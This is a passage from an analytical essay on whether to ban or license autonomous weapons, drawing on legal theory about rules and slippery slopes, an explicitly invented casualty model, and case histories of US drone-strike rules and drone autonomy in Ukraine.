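The United States, Russia and Israel would probably refuse to join such a treaty, so it would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons in large numbers. Members that fear an attack by one of those armies would give up weapons their enemy keeps. Some European governments that are willing to negotiate in Geneva might hesitate to join on those terms, especially if they have to fight alongside American forces. Britain wants any future process to draw on military and technical expertise, much of which would be missing from a conference of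 states that don't build these weapons. Russia has said that discussions in any other forum would be counterproductive.

Supporters must also decide when to leave. If they wait until the end of 2028, armies will have two more years to buy the weapons, which will make a ban more expensive for the buyers. If they leave now, Russia could say they have abandoned the CCW and use that as a reason to stop cooperating there. They could run both processes at once and use the GGE's text as the starting point for a stricter treaty, though small foreign ministries might struggle to staff two sets of talks.

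## When a fixed rule beats case-by-case authorisation

A stricter treaty would replace some of the GGE's flexible conditions with fixed rules. Lawyers and economists have long compared these two ways of writing law, mostly using peacetime examples such as speed limits. Much of their reasoning also applies to weapons, but it doesn't always favour a ban.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a command a *rule* if lawmakers settle what it requires before anyone acts, and a *standard* if someone has to work that out later, case by case. A limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to use, because people must work out what a standard requires before they act and a court must do so again afterwards. Lawmakers create a rule only once, so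 rules become more attractive as the number of decisions grows. People are also more likely to comply with a law if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

Directive 3000.09 falls between a fixed rule and case-by-case judgment. Its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a standard, but senior officials decide what it means for a particular weapon before troops use it. The commander therefore gets fairly definite limits, while the engineers who began the project had to guess what the officials would accept.

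Rules cause mistakes because they are general. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age of 16, meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. The rule is over-inclusive, because it excludes some careful 15-year-olds, and under-inclusive, because it admits some reckless adults. For Schauer, a rule exists only if people follow it even where it gives the wrong result; otherwise it is just a rule of thumb.

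A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would forbid some uses that don't endanger civilians and allow some that do. For example, it would forbid a sentry gun inside a fenced minefield that no civilian could enter, but allow a drone that attacks radars, even on a mission where a family was likely to be sheltering beside the radar. An official who decided each case separately could allow the gun and refuse the drone's mission, but would need accurate facts, enough time and no strong stake in the decision.

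Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) treats rules as ways to allocate power. A police officer who enforces a speed limit only measures speed, while one told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what speed is safe and whom to excuse. Lawmakers may sensibly prefer a crude rule if they don't trust the person who would apply a better standard. Trust is a serious concern with autonomous weapons because the officials who authorise them usually work for the government that wants to use them.

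Schauer also describes a middle course, in which officials follow a rule unless they have a reason "of great strength" to depart from it. A treaty could, for example, ban a weapon except in an emergency. But the exception would matter most when restraint was hardest, because a government losing a war would believe it had a strong reason to use the weapon.

### Why rivals settle on "none"

Enemies need limits that both sides can recognise without much negotiation. The economist Thomas Schelling used the example of poison gas in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, long passages of which appear in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). Two armies could agree to use gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Some of these limits might be fairer than a complete ban, but each army would have to guess which one the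 other had in mind, and a wrong guess could end all restraint. "No gas" is the obvious limit for both to choose, which is why limits like it are often called focal points.

Limits based on differences of degree have no obvious stopping place. Schelling asked why an army that may use ten nuclear weapons may not use eleven. The same question applies to a limit of 1,000 attacks per swarm, or to a requirement for "context-appropriate" human control. A rule that no machine may select a person to attack is much closer to a focal point, a line that each side can expect the others to recognise.

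*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that complete bans usually work better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, but it notes exceptions. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions sound absolute but have complicated definitions, and the United States and the Soviet Union followed very detailed arms treaties. Only two governments had to agree on the US-Soviet treaties, which mostly limited what they built and deployed in peacetime.

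AI fits Schelling's argument less well than gas does. CNAS points out that "no AI" is much vaguer than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI. A ban on autonomous targeting of people avoids that problem but is hard to verify. Soldiers usually know when an enemy has used gas, but they can seldom tell whether a person or a program chose a drone's target. Even if inspectors examined the software, an army could change it after they left. This matters because Schelling thought armies kept to such limits mainly for fear that the enemy would respond in kind, which the enemy can't do if it doesn't notice the violation.

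States could instead ban weapons by a visible feature. CNAS suggests that governments worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could prohibit all small armed drones, however they choose targets. Such a ban would be much easier to verify, but it would cover far too many weapons, including the remotely piloted drones that the Russian and Ukrainian armies rely on. Neither country would be likely to accept it.

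### Choices that are hard to undo

Economists have a separate argument for caution when a decision is irreversible. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict an activity somewhat if its effects may be irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later.

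*Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes two senses of the word, the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique. Every wrongful death is irreversible in the second sense, whether a soldier or a machine causes it, so that fact alone doesn't favour a ban. The argument for waiting depends on flexibility, because a government that bans a weapon can usually lift the ban later. If it allows the weapon, then after ten years its army may have reorganised around the weapon, manufacturers may have exported it and enemies may have copied it.

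Waiting is worthwhile only if someone is learning in the meantime, so the argument for waiting supports a ban on deploying these weapons better than a ban on researching them. Waiting also does harm if the weapon would have saved civilians.

Some officials use uncertainty as a reason to postpone the ban. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) interviewed people involved in the treaty talks. Some feared that states would adopt a binding treaty before they knew how armies would mainly use autonomous weapons, and so regulate the wrong things. Others thought that only a clear, high-profile humanitarian incident would produce new norms. These are reasonable predictions about diplomacy, but if governments wait for such an incident, the weapons may already be widespread when it happens.

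### Anderson and Waxman's case against a ban

The American law professors Anderson and Waxman made a detailed case against prohibition in 2013, soon after Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they argue that a ban would be unworkable because autonomy arrives in small steps. A small armed robot that scouts ahead of soldiers in a town might at first point out enemy weapons and let a soldier decide whether to fire. The next version might fire unless a soldier vetoes the attack. A later one might fire by itself and ask for permission only if it expects civilian harm above a certain level. Anderson and Waxman doubt that states could ever agree on which version to prohibit.

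Critics of a ban also expect the states most likely to build such weapons to stay out of a treaty or cheat. Much of the technology has civilian uses, and it is easier to build an autonomous weapon that ignores civilians than a lawful one. A temporary ban would not solve these problems. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Anderson makes the same objections to the moratorium Heyns proposed.

Like the roboticist Ronald Arkin, Anderson and Waxman argue on humanitarian grounds that autonomous weapons may eventually harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. If states also banned research, nobody would find out which lives the technology could have saved. Anderson and Waxman think what matters morally is whether an attacker, human or machine, consistently behaves well enough, and they don't accept that a lethal decision by a machine is always wrong in itself.

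Instead of a treaty, they recommend legal reviews of each weapon, more openness about how governments conduct those reviews, and international norms that develop along with the technology. They consider a ban unnecessary because they think existing law already provides the basic standards.

The argument about small steps also applies to permission, which weakens it as a case for a ban. Reviewers who approved the robot for attacks that a soldier could veto would also have to notice when the soldier no longer had time to do so. States have also made some progress on definitions, since the GGE has at least agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. Not every step is inevitable, either. Gubrud (2015), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a small American cruise missile designed to search a battlefield for targets by itself. The United States cancelled it in 2005 amid concerns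 about its reliability, controllability and legality, although spending on similar weapons later grew.

Cheating is a better objection to a treaty, but a government that would break one would probably ignore informal norms too. Anderson and Waxman reply that norms make selling or using unlawful weapons more politically damaging, but a treaty could also do that.

The humanitarian argument is the strongest of the three. It has more force against the broad ban that Human Rights Watch proposed, which covered development, than against the ICRC's proposal, which would not ban missile defences or radar-hunting drones. Anderson and Waxman themselves expect responsible states to begin with weapons that operate away from civilians and to program them with "hard rules", such as never firing if anyone is within a certain distance of the target. They evidently see the value of a fixed rule when the machine's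 judgment is doubtful, but they want weapon designers to choose the rule for each weapon, while campaigners want a treaty to set one for everybody.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to compare a ban with a permission that may widen. Suppose an army carries out 100 engagements a year. If people choose the targets, they cause 10 wrongful deaths. A machine causes 6 if used within its licence but 18 if used beyond it, perhaps because the army now sends it into cities. The army starts within the licence, and each year there is a 10% chance that the permission widens permanently, starting the following year.

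The chance that the permission has still not widened in year *t* is 0.9^(t−1), so expected deaths that year are:

18 − 12 × 0.9^(t−1)

Expected deaths over the first *T* years are:

18T − 120 × (1 − 0.9^T)

| Year | Chance that the permission has widened | Deaths that year under permission | Total so far under permission | Total so far under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
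| 4 | 27% | 9.3 | 30.7 | 40 |
| 5 | 34% | 10.1 | 40.9 | 50 |
| 9 | 57% | 12.8 | 88.5 | 90 |
| 10 | 61% | 13.4 | 101.8 | 100 |
| 20 | 86% | 16.4 | 254.6 | 200 |

Permission is expected to cause more deaths per year than the ban from year 5, and more deaths in total from year 10. Its expected yearly deaths exceed the ban's once the chance that the permission has widened is above one third. That threshold is the number of deaths the licensed machine prevents each year (10 − 6 = 4) divided by the number that widening adds (18 − 6 = 12).

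However, bans are not always obeyed. If a fifth of the banned engagements happen anyway, at the rate of 18 deaths per 100, deaths under the ban come to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 18 = 11.6 a year. Permission then does better for longer, with fewer deaths per year until year 7 and fewer in total until year 15.

Permission could also lead to more fighting, as Heyns feared. If it raised the number of engagements by 25%, every figure for permission would also rise by 25%, and the crossings would move to years 3 and 5. If engagements rose by more than two-thirds, permission would cause more deaths from the first year. Anderson and Waxman object that refusing to make war less harmful, in order to discourage leaders from starting one, uses endangered people as hostages. They add that some wars prevent atrocities. That is a good reason not to treat every extra engagement as a loss, but the wrongful deaths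 in those engagements still count.

| Change to the example | More deaths per year under permission from | More deaths in total from |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 5 | Year 10 |
| A fifth of banned engagements happen anyway | Year 7 | Year 15 |
| Permission leads to 25% more engagements | Year 3 | Year 5 |
| Both of the above | Year 5 | Year 8 |
| Chance of widening is 2% a year, not 10% | Year 22 | Year 45 |
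| Each year, a widened permission has a 20% chance of returning to its original limits | Never | Never |
| Both machine death rates fall by 5% a year | Never | Never |

Under the original assumptions, the permission can widen but never narrow, so its expected yearly deaths approach 18, and the ban eventually leads to fewer expected deaths unless everyone ignores it. If governments can reliably reverse a permission that has gone too far, they have much less reason to prohibit the weapon in advance. Better machines could also change the result, but the last row of the table assumes that people don't improve too, and they might with better software.

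### Which numbers evidence could supply

Investigations of past attacks can give a rough estimate of how many wrongful deaths people cause, at least where armies investigate honestly. Tests can estimate the rate for a licensed machine if they resemble real combat. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, concludes that the autonomous weapons deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan can't reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban environments. If so, it would be a poor assumption that a licensed machine does better than people in cities today, though the same assumption might still be reasonable at sea.

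The rate for a machine used beyond its licence is harder to estimate, because nobody knows in advance where the army will take it. Testers could try the machine in places and against targets that its licence excludes. Estimates of the chance of widening and the amount of cheating have to come from history, which offers few close comparisons. The effect on the number of engagements is probably the hardest to measure, since that requires knowing which attacks would not have happened without the machine.

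Averages also don't show the risk of many failures at once. A software fault could affect a thousand drones on the same afternoon, whereas a thousand soldiers are unlikely to make the same mistake together. A government might reasonably accept a slightly higher average to avoid that risk. The example leaves out the army's own casualties and the chance that giving up the weapon would lose the war.

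The dignity argument doesn't depend on the number of deaths, so its supporters would back the ban even in year 1, when it leads to four more deaths than permission. Someone who believes that commanders must use the least harmful method available may reach the opposite conclusion from the same figures.

Even a duty that allows exceptions in principle can justify a rule without any. Schauer imagines people who think all torture is wrong except the torture of torturers. They might still ban torture completely, because interrogators allowed that exception would sometimes torture the wrong person. Similarly, someone could accept that a machine may rightly kill in rare cases, yet support a complete ban because armies would misjudge which cases those were.

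## How a permission widens

The hypothetical comparison of a ban with a permission assumed a 10% chance each year that the permission would widen. Whether a figure like that is realistic depends on why officials who approved a narrow use would later approve a broader one. Warnings that they would are usually called slippery-slope arguments, and many are too vague to assess.

### A claim about causes

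Frederick Schauer set out a legal version of the argument in a 1985 article, "Slippery Slopes". Mayo explains in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* that Schauer contrasted the "instant case", the decision people face now, with a "danger case", a later decision that would be intolerable. Someone who makes the argument accepts that the instant case is harmless in itself and that people can tell the two cases apart, but claims that allowing the first makes the second more likely. A critic who says that the radar-hunting drone is already wrong is making a different argument. Mayo adds that the danger is more like a cliff than a slope if there are no intermediate cases.

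*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) uses a broader definition of a slippery slope, covering any decision you might like that materially raises the chance of others making a decision you oppose. The risk depends on whether later voters, judges and officials are likely to draw a sensible line between the two decisions, not just on whether such a line exists.

On either definition, only the risk added by the first step counts. Suppose an army with a licensed drone has a 10% chance each year of extending its use to cities, while an army under a ban has a 3% chance of dropping the ban and doing the same. Only the difference of seven percentage points counts against the permission. The invented comparison treated the ban as permanent, so it didn't make this subtraction.

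For a permission to widen, someone must also want to widen it. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, points out that the US government could in theory use its power to tax to take 100% of everyone's income, but that this power creates no slippery slope because the government has no incentive to go that far. Armies often have an incentive to extend the use of a weapon that works.

### Lower costs, changed attitudes and small steps

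The first step can make the next one cheaper without changing anyone's opinions. Volokh imagines a city where 20% of voters want no street cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or stored recordings, and 60% want cameras with both. The expense leads three in ten of those who want cameras of either kind to vote no. A proposal for the full system gets 42% of the vote and fails, but plain cameras get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition costs little and 60% support it, so the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they most opposed.

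Weapons have similar shared costs, such as factories, trained crews and test ranges. Volokh also counts experience and legal powers as things that make a later step cheaper. But this mechanism works only if cost was holding enough people back. It would not change the mind of an official who objected on principle to targeting people.

Acceptance can also change attitudes. People who have no time to study a question often treat the existing law as evidence of what is right, much as someone might conclude that a drug is dangerous because Congress banned it. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest on complex subjects, where people trust the institution that made the decision and few already hold strong views. He calls these conjectures unproven.

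People may draw a broader lesson than the decision itself. They could take approval of the radar drone to mean that machines may attack equipment that emits a military signal, or that machines that pass their tests may choose any target, which would also justify hunting people.

An approval can also make the next proposal look moderate. In an experiment that Volokh describes, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When researchers added an expensive model, people chose the mid-priced camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, a drone that hunts vehicles may look extreme next to one that hunts only radars, but less extreme once the radar drone is in service and someone has proposed a drone that hunts people.

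Small changes can escape notice because voters, reporters and legislators save their attention for large ones. If an army enlarged a drone's search area by 20% at each annual renewal, the area would be more than six times its original size after ten renewals. Growth like this escapes notice only if reviewers compare each request with the previous licence rather than the first, and nobody has to add up the changes.

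### New interests, vague words and exceptions

A permission can create a group with the motive and the means to expand it. Volokh gives the example of a government that legalises marijuana but bans advertising for it. The new industry would have money, employees and friendly legislators, and could use them to challenge the advertising ban. For a group to have this motive, it must benefit from a wider permission and not just from keeping the existing one. A drone manufacturer would probably profit from a wider permission, whereas a company that made only radar receivers might prefer the original one.

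Vague terms stretch when officials follow precedent. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, place cases on a scale from 0, the clearest to refuse, to 1, the clearest to allow. Officials treat two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. They allow a case at 0.95, then one at 0.90 because it resembles the first, then one at 0.85, and eventually one at 0.10, which they should have refused. Each comparison looks reasonable, but the first and last cases have little in common. Officials who begin with clear refusals can likewise end up refusing weapons they should allow.

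Rizzo and Whitman expect a rule to slip more when decision-makers disagree about its purpose, because each purpose gives different reasons for treating two cases as alike. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vulnerable to this. But precise rules can also be loosened if they are hard to apply. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* notes that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of eliminating the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity seemed so hard to administer. An army that allowed drones to attack only lorries carrying ammunition might similarly find the rule too hard to apply and allow attacks on all lorries.

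Emergency exceptions can become routine, much as leniency spreads among judges in Rizzo and Whitman's account. A judge who wants to spare a sympathetic defendant risks looking unprincipled by departing from earlier cases. Only an unusually compassionate judge will make the first exception, but each exception makes the next easier to defend. Similarly, the first official to waive a weapons review in wartime has to justify it, but later officials can cite earlier waivers. This happens only if officials treat exceptions as precedents, and it is more likely if nobody has to restore the normal rule when the emergency ends.

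### Success and rivalry

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had known for years about damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that they kept making repairs and the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that their analysis of the damage and the success of later missions convinced the people involved that it was safe to fly. They judged each flight against the one before, so the standard fell without anyone deciding to lower it.

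A drone's good record could mislead an army in the same way. If a drone hit the wrong target on one mission in 20, it would have about a 5% chance of completing 60 missions without an error. And an army would learn little from 60 missions over empty desert about how the drone would perform over a town. Volokh adds that people may misjudge a policy if its benefits are easier to see than its harms, or if its backers do the evaluation. Both are likely here. For example, a drone's video may show the destroyed radar but not the family sheltering behind it.

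Rivalry can also make a permission widen faster. If the enemy fields a drone that hunts vehicles, commanders will want one too. They would want one even under a ban, so rivalry is part of the slippery slope only if the first permission provoked the enemy or made it easier for the enemy to respond in kind, and it may well do both. Rizzo and Whitman describe a similar process in which public healthcare gives taxpayers a reason to regulate other people's diets, because taxpayers now pay for the consequences. An army that fields radar-hunting drones gives its enemy a reason to hide its radars and copy the drones, and that response changes what the army wants next.

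### The radar drone's licence grows

Suppose the Pentagon approves the radar drone for attacks on air-defence radars within an area of 100 square kilometres, for up to 30 minutes at a time. The drones do well and build a good safety record, so commanders ask for slightly larger areas. A substantial change would need a new senior review, but no single enlargement looks substantial. The three officials who approved the drone could have prevented this gradual expansion by writing a maximum area into their approval.

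Enemy crews then learn to switch off their radars when they hear a drone. The army wants to add a camera that can recognise a radar truck even when its radar is off. Adding the camera costs far less than developing a new weapon because the army already has the drones and trained crews. The new sensor and software should trigger a review, and any of the three officials could refuse to sign. They could also insist on tests in a town full of similar trucks.

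Once the drone can recognise vehicles, the meaning of "air-defence equipment" expands from the radar truck to the missile launcher beside it, the lorry that brings the missiles and, eventually, almost any lorry near the front. The manufacturer and the new drone units, which both gain from a wider licence, support each extension. The ICRC's proposed limit to objects that are military by nature would have allowed attacks on the launcher but not the lorries. The three officials could have set the same limit by approving a closed list of vehicle types instead of a category.

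Next, the enemy breaks through, and the deputy defence secretary waives the senior review so that the drones can search the whole front. The enemy's offensive fails, but the directive does not require an end date, so the waiver stays in force and the emergency exception becomes routine. The deputy secretary could have refused the waiver or limited it to 60 days. Congress could end the waiver only by passing a law.

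Enemy crews now abandon their vehicles when a drone approaches, and according to intelligence reports, the enemy's own drones chase soldiers on foot. Adding a heat-sensing camera would be cheap. The three officials might well have rejected this weapon if someone had proposed it at the start, but after years of attacks on vehicles it no longer seems extreme. All of this favours approval. The officials could still refuse, but nothing in the directive obliges them to. A binding ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would prevent them from approving it.

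A sequence of five steps is less likely than any one of them. If the first step had a 70% chance of happening, and each later step had a 70% chance of following the one before, the whole sequence would have a 17% chance. But an army can repeat a request that officials have refused. If officials had a 70% chance of refusing it each year, independently of earlier years, there would still be an 83% chance that they approved it within five years.

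### When the argument fails

Sometimes a permission widens because the later step is right. If trials show that a vehicle-hunting drone harms fewer civilians than the artillery it replaces, officials who approve it may simply have learned something. Rizzo and Whitman answer that a decision can be sensible in bad circumstances that an earlier decision created. For example, hunting the enemy's vehicles may be the best option left once the enemy has copied the drone. That reply works for steps driven by rivalry, but not for those driven by better evidence. If officials who knew nothing of the earlier permissions would approve the new weapon on the same evidence, the earlier permissions probably aren't to blame.

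Officials may also be able to keep a permission from widening. Volokh warns that being able to stop now doesn't mean we will be able to stop later, because the people deciding later may not agree with us. But another of Volokh's examples shows how a compromise can last. If 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want plain cameras and 30% want cameras with face recognition, the middle group can join one side to install the cameras and the other to block face recognition. The compromise holds as long as attitudes stay the same and each side prefers it to the opposite extreme. The Pentagon's review is an even stronger check, since one firm official can stop an extension, at least until someone replaces that official or waives the review.

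Refusing the first step also has drawbacks. When people reject a good policy only because they fear what may follow, Volokh calls this the "slippery slope inefficiency". A government that refused the radar drone might lose more pilots in attacks on enemy air defences. It might also rush a worse weapon into service during a crisis, so refusal could make the danger case more likely.

Some philosophers distrust slippery-slope arguments in general. *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* contends that they depend on people being bad at making distinctions and keeping to them. But people are also bad at distinguishing good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, so the same reasoning suggests that nobody should use them. This is a better reason to use them carefully than to give them up. *Living on a Slippery Slope* makes the more practical complaint that they can sound persuasive even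 when the details are vague or missing. Naming the mechanism and checking that its conditions hold partly answers this complaint.

Volokh's article does not estimate how often permissions widen. Its voting figures are invented, and it calls for historical and statistical research into which slippery slopes are real. It also concentrates on legislatures and courts, whereas a handful of officials authorise weapons. The mechanisms it describes are as consistent with a 1% yearly chance of widening as with a 10% chance.

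### Devices that resist widening

| Device | What it mainly counters | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Unnoticed small changes, and exceptions that outlast an emergency | Renewal becomes automatic, or officials delete the date |
| Limit set by statute | Pressure from new interests inside the armed forces, and routine waivers | Legislators use vague words or allow waivers of their own |
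| Published review | Unnoticed small changes, and success that people misread | The government keeps the important facts secret |
| Numerical cap | Stretching of vague terms | Pressure shifts to the number itself |
| Supermajority | New interests or changed attitudes that could swing a close vote | It may also prevent a return to stricter limits |
| Equipment that cannot take the upgrade | The falling cost of the next step | The army buys different equipment |

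A permission with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, so its supporters have to make their case again. The Pentagon on its own deleted the date in the first version of Directive 3000.09, but a date set by Congress would have been harder to remove.

Volokh suggests that opponents of a later step should negotiate how to evaluate the first one before they agree to it, while they still have bargaining power. For the radar drone, they could insist that reviewers compare every request with the original licence and count near misses as well as wrongful strikes. The Pentagon has good reasons to keep the drone's signal library secret, but it could publish the number of changes and how much the search area has grown in total.

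Rizzo and Whitman illustrate the weakness of numerical caps with a rule against executing murderers whose IQ is 70 or below. The rule stops courts from drifting case by case, but someone can always ask why the limit is 70 and not 69. Rizzo and Whitman think a line is more likely to hold if people don't see it as arbitrary. That view, like Schelling's argument about focal points, favours a rule against targeting people more than a 100-square-kilometre limit on area. For area and time, though, a somewhat arbitrary cap is probably the best available.

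A supermajority rule blocks a change only if the threshold is high enough. Volokh assumes that changing the law takes 55% of the vote, and both the plain cameras and face recognition still pass. A two-thirds rule would have stopped both, even though most voters wanted the plain cameras. The same rule would also make the full system harder to remove once a city had it. A better rule would require a large majority to widen a permission and a simple majority to narrow it.

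None of these measures does much about rivals. An expiry date might even fall in the middle of a war, when legislators would be least willing to give up a weapon. Limits that bind both sides would address the problem more directly, if each side could check that the other was complying.

A firm ban on the feared outcome can also make the first step easier to accept. Volokh argues that a constitutional right to own guns could make gun owners more willing to accept registration, because they would have less reason to fear confiscation. Similarly, a binding ban on weapons that target people could reassure those who would otherwise oppose the radar drone because of where it might lead. This is a good argument for the two-tier approach, but only if the ban covers the feared weapon and is hard to repeal. The GGE's text lacks such a ban, so it offers little reassurance.

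## What happened to lethal permissions once granted

A fair test of whether permissions to kill tend to widen should use cases that began alike, regardless of what happened later. US drone strikes outside war zones, assisted dying and the US death penalty are reasonable candidates. In each, a government allowed some people to kill others, or help them die, under stated conditions, and outsiders can follow what happened for years afterwards. The spread of autonomy in the Ukraine war fits less well because neither army has published its conditions, but it is the only one of these cases in which the machine's own role grew.

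A permission widens when its rules start to cover people or places they used to exclude. More deaths don't by themselves show that this has happened, because more people can die under the same rules.

### US drone strikes outside declared war zones

A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. Later administrations read the law as also covering al-Qaeda's "associated forces", a phrase that doesn't appear in it. The first drone strike in Yemen came in 2002, and the CIA began its strikes in Pakistan in 2004. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama's covert drone war in numbers* (2017) counts 57 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama.

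US drone strikes in Pakistan then fell sharply. The CIA struck there 128 times in 2010 but 13 times in 2015, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *CIA drone strikes in Pakistan fall to lowest level in 8 years* (2016). The United States struck three times in 2016. Donald Trump ordered 13 strikes in his first year, but nobody had documented any after mid-2018, according to New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025). The Bureau suggests that a Pakistani ground offensive drove out many militants and that the United States may have run out of targets. Strikes were already falling when Obama tightened the rules in May 2013, so the tighter rules can't explain the whole decline.

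The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) set rules for direct action outside "areas of active hostilities". Donald Trump replaced those rules with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), and Joe Biden issued the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* in October 2022.

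| | Obama, 2013 | Trump, 2017 | Biden, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could be a target | A person who posed a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons" | Lawful targets in a group that was fighting the United States or posed such a threat | A named person who posed such a threat; others by exception |
| Who approved | The agency's head if senior officials all agreed, otherwise the president | The president for new groups; officials could approve some other plans | The president, for each name |
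| Risk to civilians | Near certainty that none would be hurt | The same | The same |
| First report due | 48 hours after a strike | 14 days after an operation or campaign | 48 hours after a strike |

In 2017, the Trump administration loosened the rules most by applying the threat test to groups instead of individuals. Under Obama's rules, a low-ranking fighter generally qualified as a target only if he threatened Americans. Under Trump's, belonging to an approved group could be enough, if the laws of war allowed an attack on him. Agencies could also seek advance approval for a "persistent campaign".

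All three sets of rules let the president make exceptions, and Obama also had another way to avoid his own. In 2016 his administration declared the Libyan city of Surt an area of active hostilities, which exempted it from the 2013 rules, as Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8* explains. The United States declared 495 strikes in Libya between August and early December, while the policy's wording stayed the same. That November the administration also classed the Somali group al-Shabaab, which did not exist when Congress passed the 2001 law, as an associated force. Until then the military had attacked individual members with al-Qaeda links, or fighters who threatened its partners, but now it could target any member.

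Strikes rose steeply under Trump. US Central Command announced at least 120 in Yemen in 2017, more than double the previous peak of 56 in 2012, according to New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent*. Trump's new rules probably don't explain the rise, because they gave agencies until 14 December 2017 to get their plans approved, and most of that year's strikes came before then. He had already declared parts of Yemen and Somalia areas of active hostilities, a designation Obama had also used.

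Somalia has the clearest record of what followed. The United States carried out 14 strikes there in 2016 and 63 in 2019, a record at the time. The number fell to 16 in 2022, 18 in 2023 and 10 in 2024, then rose to 124 in 2025 (Sampson, 2026, *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year*). By 1 December 2026, the official count for the year was at least 104 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). The US command for Africa stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, so outsiders now know less about whom the strikes kill.

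Trump rescinded Biden's rules on 30 January 2025 and restored his own from 2017, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The next month Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets. A senior defence official told CBS News that the change could weaken militant groups faster but also raised the risk of mistakes and civilian deaths (*Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*). Somalia had twice as many strikes in 2025 as in 2019, although the 2017 rules were in force in both years. Hegseth's directive may account for some of the difference, as may a new campaign against the Islamic State's Somali branch. The president's priorities seem to have mattered at least as much as the written rules.

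In September 2025 the military also began to attack boats that it said were carrying drugs. By 30 November 2026 it had killed at least 246 people in 73 disclosed strikes, according to an Associated Press count relayed in Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The White House report bases these strikes on the president's constitutional powers and not on the 2001 law, so they could count as a new permission. But the administration first designated the drug gangs as terrorist organisations, and officials call the dead "narco-terrorists", so it borrowed at least the vocabulary of the older campaign. Two decades of drone strikes probably made the boat strikes easier to defend, though nobody can show that the boat strikes would not have happened without them.

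The conditions for US strikes tightened twice and loosened twice between 2013 and 2025. In the hypothetical comparison of a ban with a permission, any widening of the permission was permanent. The drone rules show that a new president can reverse a widening and that the next can restore it within weeks.

### From guidance to target selection in Ukraine

When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, neither side had published a limit on what a drone could do by itself. Pilots usually steered their drones all the way to the target. Jamming often cut the link in the last few hundred metres, so both armies began adding software that follows a target the pilot has marked and flies the final seconds alone. A person still chooses the target, so these drones are semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

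Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Those figures describe drones under heavy jamming and come largely from people who build or fly them, but even half that improvement would be hard for an army to refuse. Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, of which about 10,000 had AI features. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 Pentagon-funded guidance kits by the end of the year. This mostly expanded how widely AI was used rather than what it was permitted to decide, since the pilot still chose the target.

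Software has also begun to coordinate attacks by several drones. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used a system from the local company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with one scouting drone and two carrying bombs. Soldiers approved the attack, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes. This is more autonomy than final guidance provides, although a person still decides what to hit.

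The evidence that machines choose targets is weaker. The main example is still Russia's V2U drone, whose autonomy is disputed. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, but has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as lawless. A cautious reading is that final guidance was common by 2025, coordinated attacks were in limited use, and some Russian drones probably selected their own targets by 2026. No public evidence shows that drones routinely selected targets on either side.

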